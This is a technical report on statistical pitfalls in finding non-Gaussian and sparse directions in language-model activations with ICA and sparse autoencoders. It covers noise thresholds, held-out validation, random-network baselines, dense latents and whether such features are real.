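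Restricting the search to sparse directions, which use only a few columns, helps only if the real structure lies in such directions. A gene or a survey question may mean something by itself, but the coordinate axes of a language model's residual stream seem no more interpretable than random directions. Bickel and colleagues warn that when data has few points and many columns, projection pursuit without sparsity can find apparent structure with no statistical significance, whichever index it uses.

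### Exact limits on the imitation

Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, replaced the unspecified constant with an exact value for a different distance. For large N and d, the largest 2-Wasserstein distance from the standard Gaussian that any projection of the noise reaches is

√(d/N)

This is how far each point shifts when we spread the budget evenly. The first principal component reaches the limit, but the noise along it is still Gaussian, only slightly wider. Whitening removes the extra width, so the limit is conservative for whitened data.

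The Laplace distribution's distance from the Gaussian is 0.19, and the fair coin's is 0.64. Noise therefore can't produce a projection that looks like a Laplace distribution once there are more than about 28 points per dimension, or one that looks like a fair coin once there are more than about 2.4.

For the coin, counting equations gives a stricter limit. Each point that must land exactly on a chosen value adds one equation for the d entries of u to satisfy. Montanari and Zhou used this to show that distributions made only of spikes are impossible once N exceeds d. A scatter plot uses two directions, which have 2d entries in total, so noise can't fall along a smooth curve in the plot once N exceeds 2d.

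Real clusters have some width, and for them it helps to count directions. Among N Gaussian draws, a histogram with negentropy J appears with probability of about e^(−NJ). If we treat directions closer than some small ε as the same, there are about (C/ε)^d of them, for some constant C. Some direction can therefore show the histogram only if

J ≤ (d/N) · log(C/ε)

up to small errors in its shape. Montanari and Zhou proved a bound of this form. The two noisy clusters in the earlier example had a negentropy of 0.94, so a modest number of points per dimension is enough to exclude them.

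### What a search can find in the noise

A direction may exist even though no practical algorithm can find it. In *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) determined which histograms Lipschitz algorithms can find in projections of Gaussian noise when N is proportional to d. When the data change, the direction such an algorithm returns changes at most in proportion, at a rate that does not grow with the dimension. Many gradient-based methods have this property.

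Their answer uses the fact that a Gaussian number is the sum of many small independent random steps. Imagine building the projection of every data point in this way, all at the same time. The algorithm can't choose which way a step goes, but it can make the next step of each point larger or smaller than normal, depending on where that point has got to. It can't look ahead. If normal steps have size 1, the rule is that at every moment

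average of (step size − 1)² over the points ≤ d/N

If we ignore the signs of the projected values, Lipschitz algorithms can produce exactly those histograms that one can build, or approximate arbitrarily closely, under this rule. When signs matter, the algorithm can also push steps to one side, but doing so uses up the same budget.

For example, to pile points up at a chosen value, the algorithm has to stop them when they reach it. A stopped point has a step size of 0, which counts as 1 toward the limit on step changes, so the algorithm can hold at most a fraction d/N of the points still at any moment. With a million points in 768 dimensions, that is 768 points. If the algorithm changes the steps of all the points instead, the steps can differ from their usual size by only about 2.8%.

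When judging a find, the projections that a search can reach in pure noise matter more than all the projections that exist there. Huang and colleagues therefore treat projections outside the reachable set as the ones that suggest real structure. This is not yet a practical test, because their theorem describes the limit of large N and d and assumes independent Gaussian columns. The theorem also describes only the overall histogram, in which a single point has a negligible effect even if the projection was aimed at it. Mathematicians still don't know the full set of histograms that projections of noise can produce.

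### One million activations

Liu and Han fitted ICA to one million token positions per layer, with d = 768 for GPT-2 Small and d = 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B. The table applies the noise formulas to these sizes. The comparison with Liu and Han's results is this report's own calculation, and the lowest-kurtosis column extrapolates Grozavescu and Girolami's fit to larger samples than they tested.

| d | N | Aiming at one point, d²/N | Lowest excess kurtosis | Largest Wasserstein distance |
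|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 million | 0.59 | −0.18 | 0.028 |
| 2,304 | 1 million | 5.3 | −0.31 | 0.048 |
| 2,304 | 100 million | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.005 |

Of the 150 components that Liu and Han list, 114 have an excess kurtosis of at least 10, and the highest, in GPT-2 Small, reaches 298. Gaussian noise could not produce such values at these sample sizes. The Gemma component for references to recently mentioned alternatives has an excess kurtosis of 9.8. That is less than twice the value for noise, so its kurtosis alone is weaker evidence.

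The estimate d²/N assumes that all the points have about the same length after whitening. In general, projecting onto the direction of a point x adds |x|⁴/N to the kurtosis. A token whose whitened vector is four times as long as the rest would add 256 times as much, or about 150 in GPT-2 Small. Liu and Han's length normalisation doesn't rule this out, because they whitened the data afterwards, which can make the lengths unequal again. An analyst should therefore check the longest whitened points before relying on d²/N.

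Tokens from the same document are also not independent. Suppose 1,000 tokens come from one document, and a shared component accounts for a tenth of each token's squared length. A direction along that component gives each of these tokens a projection of about √(d/10). Together they add about 1,000 · (d/10)²/N to the average fourth power, ten times as much as a single token adds when the direction points at it. The resulting direction describes one document and may mean nothing in others.

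Single-token directions are unlikely to explain most of Liu and Han's components, for two other reasons. Their search used the log-cosh contrast, and one token can add only about √d/N to it, or less than 0.0001. Their annotators also found patterns that recur across many examples, such as the word "after", and a direction aimed at one token would not produce these.

### Real directions that the search misses

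With too little data, a search can also miss a direction that is really there. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) studies data that are Gaussian in every direction except one. Along that direction, each point's value is one of two numbers, chosen with equal probability, plus noise. After whitening, only the shape of its histogram distinguishes this direction from the others.

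A search through all directions with no limit on computing time needs a number of points N proportional to the dimension d. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a similar result for their Wasserstein index. If d/N is small enough, the measured distance from the Gaussian is close to the true one in every direction at once, so the best direction can be trusted. But finding that direction may take exponentially long. Algorithms that finish in a reasonable time need about d² points, and FastICA, starting from a random direction, needs about d⁴.

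The FastICA update explains the fourth power. A random start has a cosine of about 1/√d with the hidden direction. If the hidden direction has excess kurtosis K, one step with the cubic function gives a vector whose component along it is K times the cube of that cosine, or K/d^1.5. The sampling errors in the d entries add up to a vector of length about √(15d/N). Dividing one by the other gives the new cosine,

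K√N / (√15 · d²)

which is large only if N is of order d⁴. For the step to improve on the start at all, N has to exceed about 15d³/K². This rough calculation fits the experiments of Ricci and colleagues. With d² points per step, FastICA stayed at the level of a random direction. With slightly more than d³ it made slow and erratic progress, and with d⁴ it found the direction within a few steps.

High kurtosis greatly reduces the number of points needed, which is inversely proportional to K². For d = 768, the search needs about 1.7 billion points to make any progress if the hidden variable is a coin flip, with K = −2, but about 680,000 if K = 100. Having many hidden directions also helps, because the search only has to start close to one of them. With 768 of them, the cosine between the starting direction and the closest hidden one is typically about 3.2/√d, rather than the usual 1/√d, which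 reduces the requirement by another factor of 3.2⁴, or about 100. On patches of photographs from ImageNet, FastICA got stuck when the number of points was proportional to d, but found a non-Gaussian direction with about d² points.

Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the direction after each new data point, needed fewer points than FastICA in the same model. Ricci and colleagues proved that smoothing the index can reduce the number of points it needs to d², but the smoothed index has to be tuned to the data. They also report that Auddy and Yuan reduced the number for FastICA to d² by choosing the starting direction more carefully.

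The barrier is at d² because the hidden direction has the same mean, variance and skewness as the rest, so the fourth moment is the first to differ. One way to use that moment is to replace each point with the d² products of pairs of its entries and run PCA on the result. PCA in d² dimensions needs about d² points. By the same reasoning, a direction that first differs from the Gaussian in its sixth moment would take about d³ points. One example is a variable that is zero two-thirds of the time and ±√3 otherwise, with or without a little added Gaussian noise.

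The evidence that no fast algorithm does better than d² covers only restricted classes of algorithms. Some results apply to methods that compute low-degree polynomials in the data, and others to methods that use the data only through approximate averages. Both give the same threshold, but neither rules out a fast algorithm of another kind that does better.

### Searching fewer dimensions

Since the errors grow with d, an analyst who knows roughly where the structure lies should search only there. Grozavescu and Girolami studied measurements from a known instrument, which can pass signals into only r of the d dimensions. The remaining dimensions contain only Gaussian noise. If the real direction has negative kurtosis, mixing in any of this noise moves its kurtosis towards zero, so the analyst can search r dimensions instead of d without losing the best direction.

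In one setting, two overlapping clusters had a true excess kurtosis of −0.23. With N points in d dimensions, a full search of pure noise is predicted to find a direction with an excess kurtosis of −6.36√(d/N). The search therefore needs more than about 770 points per dimension before the real direction beats the best accidental one. In tests, the search always chose an accidental direction below this threshold and never chose one above about twice the threshold.

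If the right dimensions are unknown, PCA can estimate them, provided the signal adds to the variance. Suppose the instrument transmits the gap between the clusters with strength g. The signal then adds about g² to the variance but changes the kurtosis by only about g⁴ when g is small. PCA detects it once g² exceeds about √(d/N), while a kurtosis search over s known dimensions needs g⁴ to exceed about √(s/N). The weakest signals that the two methods can find are therefore

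g ≈ (d/N)^(1/4) for PCA and g ≈ (s/N)^(1/8) for the kurtosis search

For a fixed s, the ratio of the g that the kurtosis search needs to the g that PCA needs grows as (N/d²)^(1/8), where N is the number of points and d is the number of dimensions. Simulations gave an exponent of 0.156, with a 95% interval from 0.118 to 0.174. With 4,096 points in 1,024 dimensions, the kurtosis search needed g = 0.92 and PCA needed g = 2.2. With 262,144 points in 32 dimensions, the kurtosis search needed g = 0.49 and PCA needed g = 0.22.

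The comparison favours the kurtosis search, because it was given the right dimensions and PCA had to find them. Other parts of the theory matched the results less closely. The threshold for the kurtosis search grew as s^0.325, instead of the predicted s^(1/8). The sample size at which PCA became better was about 0.6d² in the main tests, but it changed by a factor of about 100 when the clusters produced the strongest variance in the data. The effect also largely disappeared when Grozavescu and Girolami measured prediction errors instead of the angle to the true direction.

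For activations, keeping only the first 100 principal components would reduce d²/N from 5.3 to 0.01 at a million tokens. But it would also discard any feature that contributes little variance.

Clipping extreme values is another way to limit how much they distort the kurtosis. Grozavescu and Girolami proved that clipping projections at a multiple of √(log N) reduces the error term that grows as d²/N to one that grows as d/N, apart from logarithmic factors. With a million standard Gaussian points, a cutoff of about 10.5 standard deviations would limit any single point's contribution to the kurtosis to about 0.012. Clipping also weakens real features that are rare and very strong, so it is safer to use the clipped kurtosis to check the original measure than to replace it.

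### Held-out data

The simplest check is to find the direction on one half of the data and measure its kurtosis on the other half. The means and the whitening should also come from the first half. A direction aimed at one point in the first half is a random direction relative to the second. On 500,000 held-out Gaussian points, its excess kurtosis would be about 0, with a standard error of about 0.007, even if it was above 10 on the first half. For text, each document should stay entirely in one half, so that patterns peculiar to it can't appear in both.

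Testing on held-out data can expose a false direction, but it can't find the real one. Grozavescu and Girolami started with 16 measured columns and added up to 240 columns of pure noise. As the noise columns increased, a search over all the dimensions returned directions almost at right angles to the real one, and their kurtosis on held-out data stayed near zero. With 800 held-out points, one of these directions could score better than the real one by chance. With 12,800, the real direction clearly scored better, but the search had never returned it.

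### Gaussian surrogates

To see what the search finds in noise, a researcher can generate 99 Gaussian data sets with the same N, d and covariance as the real data, and run the entire procedure on each with the same index and number of starts. If the real data were also Gaussian noise, their best score would have a 1 in 100 chance of beating the best scores from all 99 simulated sets. Unlike d²/N, this comparison works for any index and accounts for the optimiser sometimes missing the best projection.

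Real data usually need stricter surrogates than Gaussian ones, which have no unusually long points. One can make them by whitening the data, giving each point a new random direction while keeping its length, as Lyu and Simoncelli did with blocks of photographs, and then whitening again. If a candidate has higher kurtosis than the search finds in these surrogates, the lengths and the search can't account for all of it. If the points come in groups, such as tokens from the same document, the surrogates should preserve the groups too, or they will underestimate what the search can find by chance.

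### Repeated starts

Starting the search from many random directions tests whether it has found the best maximum. Grozavescu and Girolami repeated their search with 512 times as many starts and got nearly the same thresholds, so the optimiser was probably not responsible for them. But repeated starts on the same data can't rule out noise, because a direction that looks non-Gaussian only by chance is still a real maximum for that sample, and several starts may reach it.

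An analyst should therefore vary the data as well as the starting point. One way is to fit the components separately on two halves of the data and match each component to the closest one from the other half, ignoring signs. With 2,304 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest match would have a cosine of only about 0.07, so a cosine near 1 is strong evidence that the direction is not specific to one sample. A low cosine is harder to interpret, because the second search may have missed a real direction.

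## What does a non-Gaussian direction show about the network?

In GPT-2 Small, the ICA component for "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298, and its score collapsed when annotators replaced "after" with "through". Neither result shows that GPT-2 makes any use of the component. Someone who calls a direction a feature may be making any of these claims:

- **Unusual:** the histogram along the direction is less Gaussian than along most other directions.
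- **Nameable:** a person can say what the direction responds to, and can predict its values on new inputs.
- **Used:** later layers depend on the direction, so changing the projection changes the model's output in a specific way.

Whether a direction is unusual doesn't determine whether people can name it. The apostrophe component in Gemma is unusual, but Liu and Han's annotators found no name for it. The column of heights in the earlier table of coin flips is easy to name, but it is exactly Gaussian.

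The benchmark scores for ICA components don't show that the network uses them. Both tests measure how well a classifier trained on the activations performs, and such a classifier can rely on information that the network doesn't use.

### Interpretable directions in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether nameable directions require any learning. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

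- the ordinary trained model;
- the same model before training;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance;
- a model randomised in the same way, except that it kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never had the same vector twice.

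Each SAE had 64 times as many directions as the activations had dimensions, with 32 active at a time, and was trained on 100 million tokens. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 directions from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each one. The model then used the explanation to predict whether marked words in other passages activated the direction.

The trained and randomised models scored close to each other and far from the control. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens, or changing the dictionary size, gave similar results. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that SAE directions reflect anything the model has learned.

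The directions themselves did differ. In an untrained model, one direction responded to "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, medical training equipment or running shoes. In a randomised model, another responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's strongest activity was spread across different tokens. This spread grew in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. Only the trained models had directions that responded to many different words and still had an accurate explanation.

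Single-word directions are thus the ones that can also appear in an untrained network, and Liu and Han's results suggest that ranking directions by kurtosis tends to put them first.

Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models. They object to average scores that fail to show the difference between what SAEs find in trained models and what they find in random ones, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

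### How random weights preserve sparse structure

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations, of which the simpler is that the input already contains sparse features and random weights preserve them. Suppose the input is x = Dz + noise, where z is a list of sparse amplitudes and the columns of D are the feature directions. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The amplitudes in z haven't changed. Only the directions have, from the columns of D to the columns of WD.

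The same argument works for any histogram, sparse or not. Projecting the output onto u gives

u·(Wx) = (Wᵀu)·x

so every projection of the output is also a projection of the input, along another direction and possibly at another scale. If W is invertible, whitening the output gives the whitened input again, apart from a rotation. Projection pursuit would then find exactly the same histograms before and after the layer, whether W came from training or from a random number generator.

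Each token is one word out of tens of thousands, so words are sparse features even in an untrained model. Suppose such a model gives every word a random unit vector in 768 dimensions, and "after" makes up one token in 1,000. The projection onto the vector for "after" is 1 for that word and close to zero for the others, whose projections have a standard deviation of about 0.036. Across all tokens, the excess kurtosis is about 190, not far below the 298 of the "after" component in GPT-2 Small, which also has 768 dimensions.

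The other explanation is that random networks create sparse structure themselves. A non-linear step can do this, though a matrix alone can't. For example, if the input to a ReLU is a standard Gaussian variable, the output is zero half the time and has an excess kurtosis of about 2.4.

Heap and colleagues tested this with artificial data that had 512 features sharing 256 dimensions, with about five active at once. An SAE could rebuild these data from far fewer active entries than it needed for Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation. The gap was much smaller after both data sets passed through a small random ReLU network, which suggests that the network's outputs were fairly sparse regardless of the input. Heap and colleagues do not settle which explanation matters more in language models. Either way, a non-Gaussian direction may come from the text or the architecture, without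 any contribution from training.

### Preserved or used?

If a non-Gaussian direction survives in a trained network, that doesn't confirm that the network uses it, because the direction would survive in a random network too. It is still plausible that the trained network preserves the direction because it uses it. Predicting the next word requires information about the last one, so a direction for "after" would be useful even if the embeddings already supplied it.

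An intervention can test whether the network uses a component or merely contains it. For an ICA component, a researcher can set the score to its average by subtracting the right multiple of the writing vector, which leaves the other components' scores unchanged. If GPT-2 uses the "after" component, its predictions on text that contains "after" should get worse, as they would if the word were missing. If GPT-2 doesn't use the component, its predictions should get no worse than they do after equally large changes in other directions.

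The comparison with other directions is essential because almost any change to the activations alters the output slightly, even in a random network. The comparison should include directions that are equally non-Gaussian but labelled differently. A randomised model can't pass the test, because its predictions are very poor with or without the component.

The test can still miss a component that the model uses, because removing it may do little harm if the model also stores the information elsewhere. An effect from adding a large amount of a component is weaker evidence of use than an effect from removing it, since a large enough addition may change the output even if the model never relies on that direction for ordinary text.

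### Features that are active on many inputs

Searching for non-Gaussian directions can also miss features the network uses. An on-off feature has an excess kurtosis of 995 if it is active on 0.1% of inputs, but only 5.1 at 10% and −1.2 at 30%. Ranking directions by kurtosis therefore puts frequently active features near the bottom.

SAEs find directions that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Some researchers regarded them as by-products of training and added penalties to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They took the frequently active directions of one SAE, removed the subspace they span from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the rest. It learned almost no frequent directions. When they instead removed the same number of infrequent directions, the new SAE learned frequent ones as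 before. So the frequent directions reflect something in the activations and are not simply a quirk of SAE training.

Many of these directions come in nearly opposite pairs. Since an SAE entry can't be negative, an SAE needs two entries to record a variable that takes both signs. A Gaussian variable would produce such a pair, with each entry active about half the time. Sun and colleagues classified the directions by how often they were active, not by kurtosis, so it isn't clear how many of the pairs are nearly Gaussian.

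Some frequently active directions are easy to interpret. One group tracks how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Another group, in the last layer, raises or lowers the chance that the next token begins with a particular letter. The direction for R is active on 16% of tokens.

Others are hard to name but affect the output. Sun and colleagues found pairs in the middle layers whose meaning seems to depend on the text. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers then steered the model towards one side of each pair and used a language model to judge, from examples, which side the new text resembled. For the 11 pairs where steering worked best, the judgement was uncertain in only 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, but in 53% to 80%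 when they came from elsewhere. A person could still describe what one of these pairs does in a given text.

A pair in layer 25 is even harder to recognise from examples. It lies mostly in directions that the model's final weight matrix maps close to zero, so it has little direct effect on which token comes next. But its activity closely follows how uncertain the model's prediction is, and removing it makes the predictions more certain. Most of this effect disappears if the model's length normalisation is held fixed. This suggests that a large value in these directions makes the activation longer, so normalising the length shrinks everything else and flattens the prediction. The intervention is good evidence that the model uses this pair, even though its role could not have been identified by reading text.

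Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the frequent directions they found, and they suspect that some are noisy blends of sparse features. Still, their results suggest that the nearly Gaussian components left unlabelled in Liu and Han's audit may have a meaning that does not show in a list of the passages where they are most active, though they may also have none.

### Circles, sums and pairings

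Some features take more than one direction to represent. Klindt and colleagues generally treat features as directions, but accept that this may hold only approximately for properties such as an object's orientation. They cite 2024 work by Engels and others that describes features arranged in circles.

Suppose a network places the seven days of the week at equal steps around a circle in a plane, and that 1% of tokens name a day. Other tokens have no component in this plane. Every direction in the plane has an excess kurtosis of 1.5/0.01 − 3 = 147, so a search would find the plane easily, but kurtosis would not single out any direction within it. ICA would return two perpendicular directions, which would depend on sampling error or the starting point. If one pointed at Wednesday, Tuesday and Thursday would score 62% as high as Wednesday, and an annotator could label the direction "midweek"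 and miss the circle. Non-Gaussian component analysis would suit this case better because it looks only for the plane.

Other features may be nearly Gaussian because of how the network computes them. For example, a model might estimate the formality of a text by adding up 100 independent cues, each present 10% of the time. The total has an excess kurtosis of only 5.1/100, or about 0.05, so a search would miss it even if the model used it constantly. If the model computed two such totals, ICA could barely separate them, because they are nearly Gaussian and ICA can't separate two Gaussian sources. A researcher who suspected that the model represents formality could still find the direction by training a classifier on labelled texts, then test it with an intervention.

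Sun and colleagues describe a similar problem with SAEs. Frequent features are active together so often that an SAE can learn the wrong directions within the right subspace and still reconstruct the activations.

Single directions can also miss how features combine. Klindt and colleagues point out that if activations add, a blue triangle beside a red square gives the same total as a blue square beside a red triangle. A network that distinguishes the two must somehow represent which colour goes with which shape, and a list of directions for colours and shapes doesn't include that information.

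### Does ICA find independent components or sparse ones?

A direction that ICA returns is not necessarily an independent source, even when people can name it. Researchers have argued about this since 2009 in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen across the brain. They use ICA to divide fMRI recordings into maps of regions that are active together.

*Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* (Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues, 2009) claimed that the two most popular algorithms, Infomax and FastICA, succeed because they handle sparse components well, not because the components are independent. Daubechies and colleagues built artificial brain maps with a box of active points on an inactive background. A reply, *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* (Calhoun,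 Potluru and colleagues, 2013), says the algorithms separated some maps that were sparse but slightly dependent, and failed when the boxes were larger.

Calhoun and colleagues blamed the failures on the histograms of those maps. They repeated the experiment with independent sources and added a more flexible form of ICA that can handle many histogram shapes. An error below 0.1 counts as good.

| Size of the active box | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA error | Flexible ICA error |
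|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

FastICA did badly in the middle rows because the sources there have two peaks and almost no kurtosis, like an on-off variable that is on about 21% of the time. The flexible method separated them, so independent sources don't have to be sparse. Calhoun and colleagues also emphasise the last row, where FastICA did best even though nearly all the points were active.

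The last row is less decisive than it looks because, as Calhoun and colleagues show, the measure of sparsity depends on whether one measures from the background or from the typical value. When almost every point is active, the map is sparse if measured from the typical value, since only the few inactive points stand out.

They also convincingly dispute a claim that the algorithms had separated Gaussian sources by exploiting sparsity. Each source was actually a mixture of two Gaussians with different variances and had an excess kurtosis of more than 3, so ordinary ICA should succeed.

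Both sides accept that the algorithms can separate some dependent sources, and Calhoun and colleagues say this was common knowledge at the time. Others optimised sparsity directly despite the dispute, and *Hemodynamic matrix factorization for functional magnetic resonance imaging* describes several such methods for brain imaging.

A successful fit to a language model is therefore not evidence of independent sources either. A researcher who wants to claim independence should measure it, for example by checking whether two components tend to have large scores at the same tokens in new text. Some dependence is likely, because related topics often occur together.

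### Are the directions real?

One view is that non-Gaussianity gives a reason to treat some directions as real that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The axes of the residual stream are partly an artefact of the optimiser. But if two researchers recorded the same activations in coordinates related by any invertible matrix, their data would differ only by a rotation after whitening, so a perfect search would find the same components in both.

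Klindt and colleagues come closest to this view in *From superposition to sparse codes*, though they argue from sparsity, which is only one way to be non-Gaussian. They rely on a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify objects recovers the variables that generated its inputs, up to a linear transformation. Sparse coding can then undo that transformation, but it can't recover the variables' original order or scale. If this is right, the directions correspond to things in the world, and a researcher discovers them.

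They acknowledge that assuming such variables exist is controversial, "akin to positing the existence of an ideal Platonic reality". The theorem also requires perfect training and as many dimensions as variables, whereas a network in superposition has fewer dimensions than variables.

Another difficulty is that non-Gaussianity depends on which texts the researcher chose, even though it doesn't depend on the coordinates. Suppose a direction for legal language is on for 0.1% of tokens in web text but 21% of tokens in a collection of contracts. Its excess kurtosis is 995 on the web text and about zero on the contracts, although the network's weights are the same.

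The other view is that a set of directions is a convenient description, which should be judged by how well it helps us predict and intervene. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) take a position close to the part of this view about prediction. They define a feature by what people can recognise, and are open that this definition is pragmatic. In the underlying test, people see images that strongly activate a direction and then predict which of two new images will also activate it.

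They replaced the human judges with an automatic measure of image similarity. In the early layers of an image network, this measure agreed moderately well with people's judgements. On this measure, directions found by K-means, a simple clustering method, scored better than those found by ICA or a sparse autoencoder. The least Gaussian directions are therefore not always the easiest for people to recognise.

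SAE behaviour also gives some support to the pragmatic view. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reviews evidence that larger dictionaries often split a feature into narrower versions instead of adding new ones. For example, a direction for numbers may stop responding to dates once the dictionary has a separate direction for dates. Many SAE directions can also be approximated as combinations of a smaller set of more basic ones. If the network had one true list of features, we might expect the lists from different dictionaries to agree more closely.

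Klindt and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that the disagreement may come from the SAEs, whose very simple encoder provably can't recover sparse features as well as the best methods. Dates and numbers are also not independent, so the theorems that guarantee a unique answer don't apply to them. Someone who thinks the directions are real can therefore hope that a better method will produce a single list. The pragmatic view doesn't require one, since the broad direction can be used for one task and the narrow ones for another.

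The two views also disagree about particular directions. On the first view, the direction for "Stark" in an untrained network is real because it reflects a regularity in the text. On the second, pragmatic view, it is worth little because the network has no useful behaviour to explain. The total for formality is nearly Gaussian, so non-Gaussianity gives no reason to single it out, but the pragmatic view would count it as a good feature if changing it reliably made the model's writing more or less formal.
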